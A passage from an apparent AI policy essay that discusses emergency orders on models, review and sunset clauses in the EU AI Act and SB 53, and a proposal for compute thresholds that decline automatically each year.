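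The withdrawal also did not revise any rule, so when Anthropic restored the models, other developers had no new threshold to check their own models against. A government could act just as quickly and avoid some of these problems by publishing the criteria for an order in advance and giving the company written reasons. The order could also expire after 30 days unless an independent reviewer agreed that the evidence justified extending it.

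### Review dates and expiry dates

The AI Act has review clauses and a weak form of sunset clause. The Commission must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but its 10²⁶ threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

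AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency laws are the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Duties to publish information do go out of date more slowly than detailed safety requirements. But transparency laws still use a fixed numerical threshold to determine who has those duties, so they can lose much of their effect if the threshold goes out of date.

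A full sunset clause would force a new decision, but a divided legislature might fail to agree and let the whole law lapse. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting only the threshold expire. For example, the law could divide the threshold by three each year unless a regulator published evidence for a different value. A threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Developers would know the scheduled values in advance, and a deadlock would no longer keep an outdated threshold in place. If training methods improved more slowly than expected, the threshold would cover too many harmless models, but the added burden would be small as long as crossing it triggered only registration and standard tests.
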